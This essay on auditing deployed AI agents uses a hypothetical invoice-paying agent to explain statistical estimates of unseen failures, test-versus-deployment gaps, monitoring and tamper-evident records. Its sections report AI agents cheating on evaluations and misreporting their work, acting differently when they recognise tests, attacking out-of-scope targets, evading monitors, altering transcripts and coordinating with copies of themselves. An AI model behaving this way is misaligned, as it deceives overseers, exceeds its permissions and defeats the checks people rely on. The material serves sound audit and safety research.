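The bound concerns failures that a tester would recognise. Another method estimates how often the agent will do something it has not done in any test. The auditor sorts the test runs into kinds of behaviour, counts the kinds that occurred exactly once and divides by the number of runs. If 12 kinds occurred once in 500 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind of behaviour is about 12/500, or 2.4 percent.

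This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If we remove one of the 500 runs at random, the chance that its behaviour doesn't appear among the other 499 is 12 in 500, because 12 runs showed a behaviour that occurred only once. Adding a new run to the 500 is almost the same situation, so the chance that it shows a new behaviour is about the same.

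For the purchasing agent, 2.4 percent is about 240 invoices a month on which it does something that did not appear in the tests. Most of these behaviours may be harmless, such as a politer way of asking for an order number. But an auditor should check whether any of the 12 kinds of behaviour already seen once are unmapped.

The auditor needs an upper limit as well as the estimate, because an estimate of zero doesn't guarantee that the tests caught every behaviour. The formula gives zero if no kind of behaviour occurred exactly once in 500 runs, but a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 invoices could easily have been absent from those runs.

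#### From rain forests to software

Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many of the insects in a rain forest belong to species they have not yet caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzers, programs that test other software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Each route an input takes through the software counts as a species.

In one example, a fuzzer gave 63.6 million inputs to an image-reading program over 12 hours. It found no crashes, and 447 routes through the program occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new route was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. A first crash would also have counted as a new route, so its estimated chance could be no higher. After another 12 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

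Böhme compared this with the time since the last discovery, a measure that testers often use. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had last found a new route 18 minutes earlier, and after 24 hours, only 31 seconds earlier. A tester relying on those times might have concluded that the search had become less complete, when it had become much more complete. An auditor should therefore be wary if engineers say they have seen nothing new for a week.

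#### Deciding when to stop

Engineers usually check results as they go and stop when they look good enough. This biases an ordinary upper limit, because engineers are more likely to stop during a lucky stretch. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a limit that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

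Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler bets against the claim that at least 2 percent of runs will show a new kind of failure. The gambler gains a little after each run without such a failure and loses more after each run with one. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large profit is evidence that the claim is false. The algorithm makes such bets against every possible percentage and reports the highest one it has not yet ruled out. On records of real coding agents, this gave tighter limits than a Good-Turing limit, even one valid for only a single look at the data.

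Li, Hays and colleagues also suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have dealt with it. A forged invoice from a different supplier is then not new if the supplier-file rule would stop it, but a payment that avoids the rule is new even if its result looks familiar.

#### Thinly tested situations

Testing an agent once in a situation may not give much reason to trust it there. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore measures the share of real use that falls in situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. If 20 percent of invoices fall in these blind spots and the agent gets 99 percent of the others right, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 79 to 99 percent, and good results on common invoices can't narrow that range.

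The researchers found that about 95 percent of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples, both in data from wearable motion sensors and in records of 275 hospital admissions. This figure is less alarming than it looks, because sorting 275 patients by detailed diagnosis codes leaves most codes with only a few patients. The researchers also treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, which gives any situation that never occurred a probability of zero. An auditor can apply the same idea to agents, but the 95 percent figure does not carry over to them.

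*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026), a related study, used data much closer to the purchasing agent's work. It analysed 251,734 cases from a multinational company's purchasing records, which include orders, deliveries and invoices. Describing each situation only by the latest activity gave 42 distinct situations. Adding details such as the type of item, the size of the transaction and whether a person or a system had acted raised the number to 668.

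The company's records could contain many examples of a situation but few of a particular decision made in it. For instance, staff may have received thousands of invoices for office supplies but removed a payment block on only a few. Pal and Bhattacharya report that the share of poorly supported decisions rose from 1.65 to 12.53 percent when they added detail. But the lower figure covers decisions with fewer than 50 examples, and the higher figure covers decisions with fewer than 1,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added detail. The records also describe the company's existing process, and a language model might make choices that appear nowhere in them.

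### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer who has tested only a thousand uses may want to know what will happen over millions. Counting failures loses information, because an invoice that the agent gets wrong 5 percent of the time and one it never gets wrong usually look the same after a single run. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure the probability that each input produces the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the maximum in a much larger set of inputs.

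Suppose the auditor runs the agent 200 times on each of 1,000 invoices. The agent fails at least 1 percent of the time on each of the worst 1 in 100 invoices, and 5 percent of the time on the very worst. The method uses the negative natural logarithm of each probability, which is 4.6 for 1 percent and 3.0 for 5 percent. Going from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000 therefore multiplies this value by 0.65. If the next tenfold increase does the same, the value falls to 1.95, so in a month of 10,000 invoices the agent would have about a 14 percent chance of failing on the worst one.

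Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to forecast record floods, is the basis for expecting the pattern to continue. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values rather than two, which they call the Gumbel-tail method. With only ten values, one odd invoice can change the forecast considerably.

Researchers tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. This is a useful improvement, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was still equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

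The researchers also gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no test had produced a probability above one half, the average errors were 14 and 18 points. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what an agent does when it has tools.

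Later work offers some support. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a test with 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests. Estimates from 30 percent of them were a reliable guide to the worst cases among the other 70 percent. However, the second group was only slightly more than twice as large as the first, and a random split could easily have put paraphrases of the same request in both. The test is therefore weak evidence about forecasts over a thousandfold increase.

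*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that the Gumbel-tail method forecasts its worst risks more accurately. This could help an auditor, though failures that are easier to forecast are not necessarily less frequent. An auditor would also want to check the forecast on tasks the developer did not use for fine-tuning.

Rare events remain hard to measure precisely. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of real use also become less informative as events get rarer. It proposes a way to estimate very small probabilities without access to the model's internals, which would suit a company that rents its model.

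### When the assumptions fail

These methods all assume that the test runs resemble real use, that a person or program recognises failures, and that nobody is searching for the agent's weaknesses. The auditor has to check each assumption because a false one won't show up in the calculations.

Suppose every test invoice is in dollars but 5 percent of real invoices are in other currencies. After 300 clean runs, the auditor can limit the failure rate on dollar invoices to about 1 percent but has learned nothing about invoices in other currencies. If all of those went wrong, the company would have almost 600 bad invoices a month instead of 100. Good-Turing estimates have the same limitation, because invoices that the company never samples can't produce a new kind of behaviour in the tests. The auditor can correct this by sampling from the company's real invoices, or by weighting the results if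 some kinds are over-represented. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to known differences between test and real inputs. Jones and colleagues did not study differences between test and real queries, and their largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

A poor detector also makes the results look too good. If the company's checks detect only half of all wrong payments, 300 apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 2 percent. The automatic judge in *ASEval* did much better. In 200 cases that people also labelled, it missed only two of 50 failures and raised five false alarms among the other 150 cases. An auditor who used it on 300 harmless runs should therefore expect about ten false alarms for people to check.

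But that accuracy applies only to failures the judge had been told to look for. Ma and colleagues also gave each run a general safety score. For four models, they report the scores of cases that never triggered the intended failure. Of these cases, 14 percent scored below 4 out of 5 because the agent did something else unsafe. A company that checks only whether the agent paid a forged invoice may not notice that the agent sent the forger a list of the company's suppliers.

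A Good-Turing estimate also requires the detector to sort behaviour into sensible categories. If engineers put every wrong payment into one category, new categories will soon stop appearing and the estimate will fall close to zero. If they treat every difference in wording as a new category, almost every run will be unique and the estimate will approach 100 percent. An auditor should read the sorting rules before the result, and ideally see how much the estimate changes under another reasonable set of rules.

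Adversaries are the most serious problem, because a forger doesn't choose invoices at random. Suppose one invoice design in 10,000 would cause the agent to pay the wrong account. Honest suppliers might never send it, but a forger who finds it can send it every day, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. Forecasts of the worst case are more relevant, but Jones and colleagues based theirs on attacks drawn from a fixed source and did not let attackers learn from the model's answers.

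In *ASEval*, the same agents' average failure rate was twice as high against attack techniques designed for agents as against older techniques. A company that had tested only the older techniques would have measured that failure rate accurately but missed the higher one. For attacks, an auditor should therefore report the methods tried, the testers' skill and the time they had, rather than a single failure rate.

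## When the agent tested differs from the agent in use

Suppose the purchasing company's engineers run 300 randomly chosen invoices through a copy of the agent, and an auditor finds no mistakes. The engineers have disconnected the copy's email tool to avoid bothering suppliers. The copy's memory is also empty, while the agent in use has eight months of notes on suppliers. The result is good evidence about the copy, but the auditor still needs a reason to believe it applies to the agent in use.

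Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the weak point is the reason for thinking a test result applies to the system in service. A test can meet every procedural requirement and still not support a claim about that system. Their subject is military, but an agent that handles invoices raises the same problem. The engineers may have tested the agent in a different set-up, the agent may have behaved differently because it recognised the test, or something may have changed since the test.

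### Different instructions and safeguards

Developers often test a model without the protections they sell it with, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later found a drop of more than a hundredfold in its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, which suggests how much the production set-up can matter.

OpenAI compared its production software and instructions with the short, generic instructions it uses for research models. It calls the experiments preliminary. In one passage it says the production set-up was ChatGPT's, and in another that it was that of Codex, its coding product. Both passages give a ratio but not the underlying rates, which a customer needs. In a similar test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on planted targets in 55.4 percent of runs. A hundredfold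 reduction would lower that to about one run in 180. That test used only the hardest tasks, so rates on ordinary tasks should be far lower.

The purchasing company rents its model and writes its own instructions, so its agent runs in neither of the set-ups that OpenAI compared. The hundredfold figure is a good reason for the company to test its own set-up, but the company can't use it to lower a failure rate that somebody else measured.

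Another of OpenAI's comparisons is closer to the agent's work. OpenAI tested models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must ask the user before acting. The models worked in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and OpenAI counted the runs that ended badly.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | GPT-6 Astra without the policy | GPT-6 Astra with it |
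|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to outsiders | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut unauthorised transactions fivefold for Sol but by only a little over a third for Astra, the newer model, so an auditor can't assume that an instruction will help a new model as much as it helped the one tested. The tests were deliberately adversarial, so the 4.3 percent figure doesn't predict results for ordinary purchases. But if the company tested its agent with such a policy and an engineer later shortened the prompt to save money, the test results would no longer describe the agent in use.

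Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the model with its cyber classifiers off. These filters block dangerous hacking activity. AISI gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

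These figures show that Astra was more prone than Sol to this kind of attack under the same conditions. The figures don't include the rate with the filters on, and they have little bearing on an agent that only reads invoices. As a hypothetical example, if the filters stopped 99 of every 100 such attacks, the 29.2 percent rate would fall to about 0.3 percent. A customer who relies on the filters should ask the developer what share they actually stop.

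The wording of the task also affected how often Astra attacked out-of-scope targets. OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, gives a lower count from AISI's tests. Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

These tests seem to support opposite conclusions about which model is more likely to exceed its scope. In OpenAI's test with planted targets, Sol attacked in more than half the runs and Astra in none. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both tests left out the cyber safeguards and concerned agents exceeding their scope, so the claim that "the newer model stays within bounds" can be true in one situation and false in another. An auditor who reads such a claim should ask how the test was set up as well as what the score was.

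### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers usually measure it by reading the model's written reasoning and counting the runs in which the model mentions a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did this for OpenAI in six test environments. It found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of Astra's runs, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in them were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

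These percentages are probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. OpenAI found that Astra could do more than earlier models without written reasoning and had more control over what it wrote.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how an agent behaves, though. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in comparable real situations, taken from anonymised Codex records. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning or restriction or looks for a way around it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), reasoning about being evaluated appeared in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones, depending on the model.

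All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they know someone is watching. Success seemed to depend on what a model guessed the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for part of an attack.

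That comparison could be misleading, since the runs with wrong guesses may have been harder for other reasons. But Hsu and Arnesen also changed the instructions directly. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, while telling it the right objective and telling it the wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This is fairly good evidence that the guess affects behaviour. However, the test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

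A smaller experiment on an Anthropic model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

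If the effect is real, even the 34 percent may underestimate how often the model cheats when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose the model recognised half of the unmarked runs as tests, and that recognition always reduced its cheating rate to 7 percent. The rate in the other half would then have to be 61 percent to give an average of 34, so the measured rate would be 27 points too low.

The purchasing company could easily copy this design by running the same 300 invoices twice, once with a line saying that they are a test. If the agent does better with the line, its ordinary test results probably also overstate how well it performs in use. If it does equally well both times, the company learns less, because the agent may have recognised both sets as tests. A supplier name like "Test Supplier Ltd" would be enough to reveal this.

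AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its supply-chain results. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that its targets are fake, the 29.2 percent figure is weak evidence about real networks. But believing that a target is fake is not much of a defence for an agent that can't reliably tell. AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents other companies' models had declared parts of a real environment to be simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. AISI also found that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

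### When the agent cheats

An agent may also score well without doing the work. When AISI began checking for cheating, it found attempts by every model it tested, and the models didn't reliably disclose them when asked. An auditor who finds cheating has to decide how to count those runs, and that decision can change the result more than the agent's behavior does.

METR (2026) had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

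| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding an answer that won't be available in real work. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting numbers as a robust measurement. It also thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so the cheating rate partly reflects how the test was set up.

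A test of the purchasing agent could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent processes 100 test invoices. It matches 80 correctly on its own, gets 5 wrong and copies the other 15 from an answer file that an engineer forgot to delete. Its accuracy is 80 percent if copying counts as failure, 95 percent if it counts as success and 94 percent if the auditor excludes those invoices. The live system has no answer file, so I would report 80 percent only as a lower bound, alongside the other two figures. I would also report the copying as a separate finding, because it shows that the agent uses files nobody meant it to have.

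### Changes after the test

A new version of a model can reverse an old test result. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over the network in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The models ran without safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, a company that had relied on Sol's failures to judge what an agent could break into would have had to redo its assessment for the next model.

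The developer can update a model or its filters without the purchasing company doing anything, so the company may not hear about the change. The company also makes changes itself, and OpenAI warns that security gaps often result from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looks important to the person making it.

Changes in an agent's memory are the hardest to notice. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps information between tasks is not the same agent from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared an update. The purchasing agent might note in March that one supplier often changes its bank account and that queries only cause delay. By June, that note could make it easier to fool than the agent the engineers tested, even though the model, prompt and tools are the same.

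The company doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. A reasonable set of triggers might be:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model or alters its safeguards | Everything that depends on the agent's judgment, including forged invoices and hidden instructions |
| The company edits the agent's instructions | The behaviour the edit concerns, and a random sample of ordinary invoices |
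| The agent gets a new tool | The tool's own permissions, and every pair of actions that includes it |
| Someone widens a permission or raises the payment limit | The new boundary, and work that used to go to staff |
| The agent's memory grows for a set period, such as a month | The same invoices on a copy with the current memory and on a copy with none |
| The agent starts a new kind of work | A random sample of that work |
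| Staff find an incident or an unexplained near miss | The behaviour itself, in the set-up where it happened |

If a new tool adds one action to the agent's existing 20, the number of ordered pairs of actions rises from 400 to 441, so a tester has only 41 new pairs to read through. A new model doesn't require retesting the bank's payment limit, because that limit is outside the agent. The more a company relies on such controls, the less it has to retest when the agent changes.

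To catch unannounced changes, the company can run the agent on the same 300 invoices every week. Suppose the agent normally gets 1 percent wrong, or about three, and the company investigates whenever it gets seven or more wrong. The company would have a false alarm in about 3 percent of weeks. If an update tripled the error rate, the company would have about an 80 percent chance of catching it in the first week. The copy of the agent used for this check needs the agent's current memory but shouldn't keep any memory of the check.

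Richard and colleagues recommend renewing the baseline in this way, monitoring the agent in service, and stating the conditions under which old evidence expires. Someone should be responsible for each condition. These conditions also affect how long an auditor's opinion remains valid.

### What continuous monitoring adds

Monitoring covers the agent in use, with its real tools, memory and instructions, so the company doesn't have to argue that a test copy resembles it. It can also detect gradual changes between tests. But it can't show how the agent would respond to a forgery that no one has sent yet, and it often reports an event only after the money has gone.

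It also depends on a monitor that detects the problem. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, but reports that the model can sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers instruct it to sabotage a task. An agent can also disable the monitoring by mistake. Infobae describes a case in which a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off.

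Knowing about a monitor may also change an agent's behaviour. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues on ten mostly older models. The models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. Two-option dilemmas differ greatly from paying invoices, and the wording of the rules varied from value to value. Still, if the purchasing company monitors payments but not comments on orders, an agent's good conduct in the payments is weak evidence of how it behaves in the comments.

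OpenAI uses monitoring, fixed tests and auditing agents that search for failures. The auditing agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. These results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the auditing agents were trying to provoke it.

### Replaying real work

A defender of testing could answer much of this by saying that companies should use real test cases instead of inventing them. OpenAI did so before releasing Astra. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra generate a new one, while another program simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI then did the same with Sol and had a monitor look for misaligned behaviour in both sets of results.

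In the replay, Astra received 34 serious flags (0.063 percent of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135 percent). OpenAI would have struggled to measure rates this low with invented tests. Despite its lower total, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

The replays were fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed a language model an original and Astra's replay and asked which was real, it chose the replay 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6 percent of replays, far below the rates in Apollo's tests. But the rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was only 0.76 percent, so some replays were still recognizable as tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI explains that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal a test even when it is built from real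 conversations.

Awareness of being tested doesn't seem to explain Astra's advantage over Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. That check can't exclude tasks in which a model was aware of the test but didn't write it down. OpenAI describes the replay as evidence mainly about its internal use, since customers give the model different work. Because each replay covers one agent's final turn, the method would probably miss behaviour that develops between agents over several days, such as the message board before the Hugging Face attack.

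The purchasing company could replay last month's invoices through a new version of its agent, with a simulated bank, before letting it pay anyone. Once the agent is in use, an auditor could draw 300 of its real payments at random and check them against orders, deliveries and bank records. This second method largely avoids testing the wrong agent when the claim is about performance between January and June, because the payments came from the agent in use and nothing about them suggested a test. If the developer replaced the model in April, the auditor should sample payments from before and after the change separately, since a good six-month average could hide poor performance in May.

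## How independent the records and the reviewer are

An audit that compares 300 real payments with orders, delivery notes and bank records depends on those records being accurate. If the agent can edit delivery notes, it can make a false payment look correct. The audit also depends on the reviewer, which may be a second AI agent with the same weaknesses as the first.

### Who could have altered a record

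The weakest record is the agent's own account of what it did. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents could pass tests by writing code that broke the specification. In 22 percent of their reports, the agents described rule-breaking code as compliant. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 84 percent of the cases in which it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. The researchers could check the reports because they had kept a record of every action where the agents couldn't reach it. An auditor who has only the agent's note "matched to delivery note" can't make that check.

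The provider is whoever runs the agent's model or software. A log written by the provider's software is better than one whose contents the agent chooses, but it protects against the agent only if the agent can't interfere with the recording. After the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7 percent of the agent transcripts they examined. A provider's log also doesn't protect against the provider's staff, who can usually edit it.

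An externally witnessed log makes later edits visible. A program computes a short fingerprint of the whole log, say every hour, and sends it to an outsider. If somebody changes a March payment in June, the log no longer matches the fingerprint that the outsider kept in March. The system also signs each tool call, so the auditor can tell which software made it. However, the fingerprints can't expose a record that was already false when it entered the log.

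Attested execution stops the provider from inventing a record and passing it off as the agent's. The agent's software runs in an enclave, a protected part of a processor, which produces a signed statement identifying the code it is running. The auditor compares this statement with the approved code and checks that the key used to sign the agent's records belongs to that code.

Ghanem and Al-Bander rank the four kinds of record by the tampering an auditor could detect:

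| Tampering | Agent's own account | Provider's log | Externally witnessed log | Attested execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits its record | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company or its host changes a stored record | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The provider rewrites a stored record | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The provider invents a record before storing it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Somebody compromises the enclave or the hardware maker | No | No | No | No |

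Even the strongest record proves only what ran and what it did. If a forger tricks the purchasing agent into paying, attested execution will prove to the auditor that the agent made the payment, but not that it was deceived.

Attested execution is also still rare. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an organisation that works on outside audits of AI developers. Both sides approved the code before AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's model weights entered an enclave at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This arrangement protected one evaluation, but an agent in use calls tools for months, and Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attesting those calls too.

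The purchasing company may be able to get its most important evidence more simply, from its bank. The bank keeps its own record of every payment, which neither the agent nor the developer can change. If the auditor gets that record directly from the bank, it is better evidence of where the money went than any log of the agent's actions. The bank's record doesn't show why the agent paid, though, so the auditor still needs a reliable log to find out whether the agent looked at the delivery note.

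### What a record covers

A genuine record can still mislead an auditor if it is incomplete. Suppose an agent made 10,000 payments in a month, but the company's export program stopped after the first 8,000. Nobody has altered the file, and an outsider holds its fingerprint. An auditor who draws 300 payments from it cannot find an error in the 2,000 missing ones, which cover the last six days of the month.

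Ghanem and Al-Bander report a real case of this kind. A company that provides verification services had taken fingerprints of the content at 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its program might have read only part of the content. For 74 of these, the program had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The fingerprints were correct for what the program had read, and signing or witnessing them would not have revealed that the rest was missing.

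They therefore want every record that supports a conclusion to come with a declared scope, stating whether the reading finished, which set the record came from, and what was left out and why. Without this, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part the record shows. The purchasing company's export would need a line such as "all payments from 1 to 30 June, 10,000 in total, none excluded", which the auditor could compare with the bank's count.

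Scope is especially easy to get wrong when several agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the planning behind a decision may be spread across many agents, so no single log contains all of it. Copies of the purchasing agent used comments on orders to teach each other to make short payments. A complete and attested log of payments would have left those comments out.

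### Three kinds of independence

Accountants usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead grade it from 0 to 3 on three scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent |
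| 1 | A second team with the same managers | A different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The provider or the company |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most the same cloud service | Only somebody who falsified it at the start |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | No AI components, and the auditor gets the data separately | Only somebody who broke the enclave or its hardware |

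Two AI agents share a weakness if they share the part that causes it, so an auditor needs to know the model, safeguards and tools of both. If either side won't disclose them, the audit can score at most 1 on the middle scale, because both agents might use the same model.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because somebody who wants an undeserved clean opinion needs only one way to get it. They could pressure the auditor, exploit a weakness the agent and the auditor share, or change the evidence. A regulator's own auditor would therefore get a grade of 0 if it used the company's model and relied on the agent's account of itself.

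Existing rules only partly address the independence of records and reviewers. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers the auditor's impartiality but not shared components or altered evidence. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically but doesn't require logs that reveal tampering.

### The chance that both miss the same fault

Suppose the agent misses a fault with probability p_A and the reviewer misses it with probability p_B. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is p_A × p_B. For example, if each probability is 10 percent, the chance that both miss the fault is 1 percent.

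To allow for shared weaknesses, give each party a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss minus p_A × p_B. The standard deviation of a score that equals 1 with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ × √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

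If the agent and the reviewer each miss 10 percent of faults, the chance that both miss the same fault depends on the correlation between their misses, ρ. It is 1 percent if ρ is 0, 5.5 percent if ρ is 0.5 and 10 percent if ρ is 1. When ρ is 1, the reviewer misses every fault that the agent misses, so the review adds nothing.

A company might hope to solve this by adding reviewers. If n reviewers have the same miss rate and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average score is

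p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent reviewers it would be p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than two.

Real AI reviewers seem to be about this closely correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the errors of nine language models that labelled the same items. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The models came from seven families, so using several developers' models gave much less independence than a company might expect.

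Systems can fail together even when they share no components. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, two unrelated models and a human clerk might all misread a badly smudged bank account number.

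The cause of the correlation between reviewers' misses matters when a company decides whether to add more reviewers. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults and the correlation is about 0.44. If the correlation comes from faults that fool every reviewer, about 4.6 percent of faults will get past nine reviewers. If it comes from faults that vary gradually in difficulty, only 0.9 percent might. Taiko Toeda replicated the calculations and pointed out that measurements of pairs of reviewers can't distinguish these cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander now treat the higher figure as an upper limit. Their argument for using a different kind of reviewer is still persuasive for hidden instructions, because an attack that works on one copy of a model will often work on another.

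### Where the 5.9 percent comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this reasoning to an agent that checks invoices. An internal audit team reviews the agent's work using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that this audit would find and report only 5.9 percent of the faults the first agent missed, even among faults that leave a trace in the logs.

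The calculation uses three values. Each agent misses 10 percent of faults, 90 percent of these misses have a common cause that affects both agents, and the team reports 60 percent of what its agent finds. Suppose the company receives 1,000 forged invoices:

1. The first agent misses 100 of them.
2. A common cause accounts for 90 of these, so the second agent misses them too.
3. The second agent catches nearly all of the other ten, and about 9.9 on average.
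4. The team reports 60 percent of 9.9, which is about 5.9.

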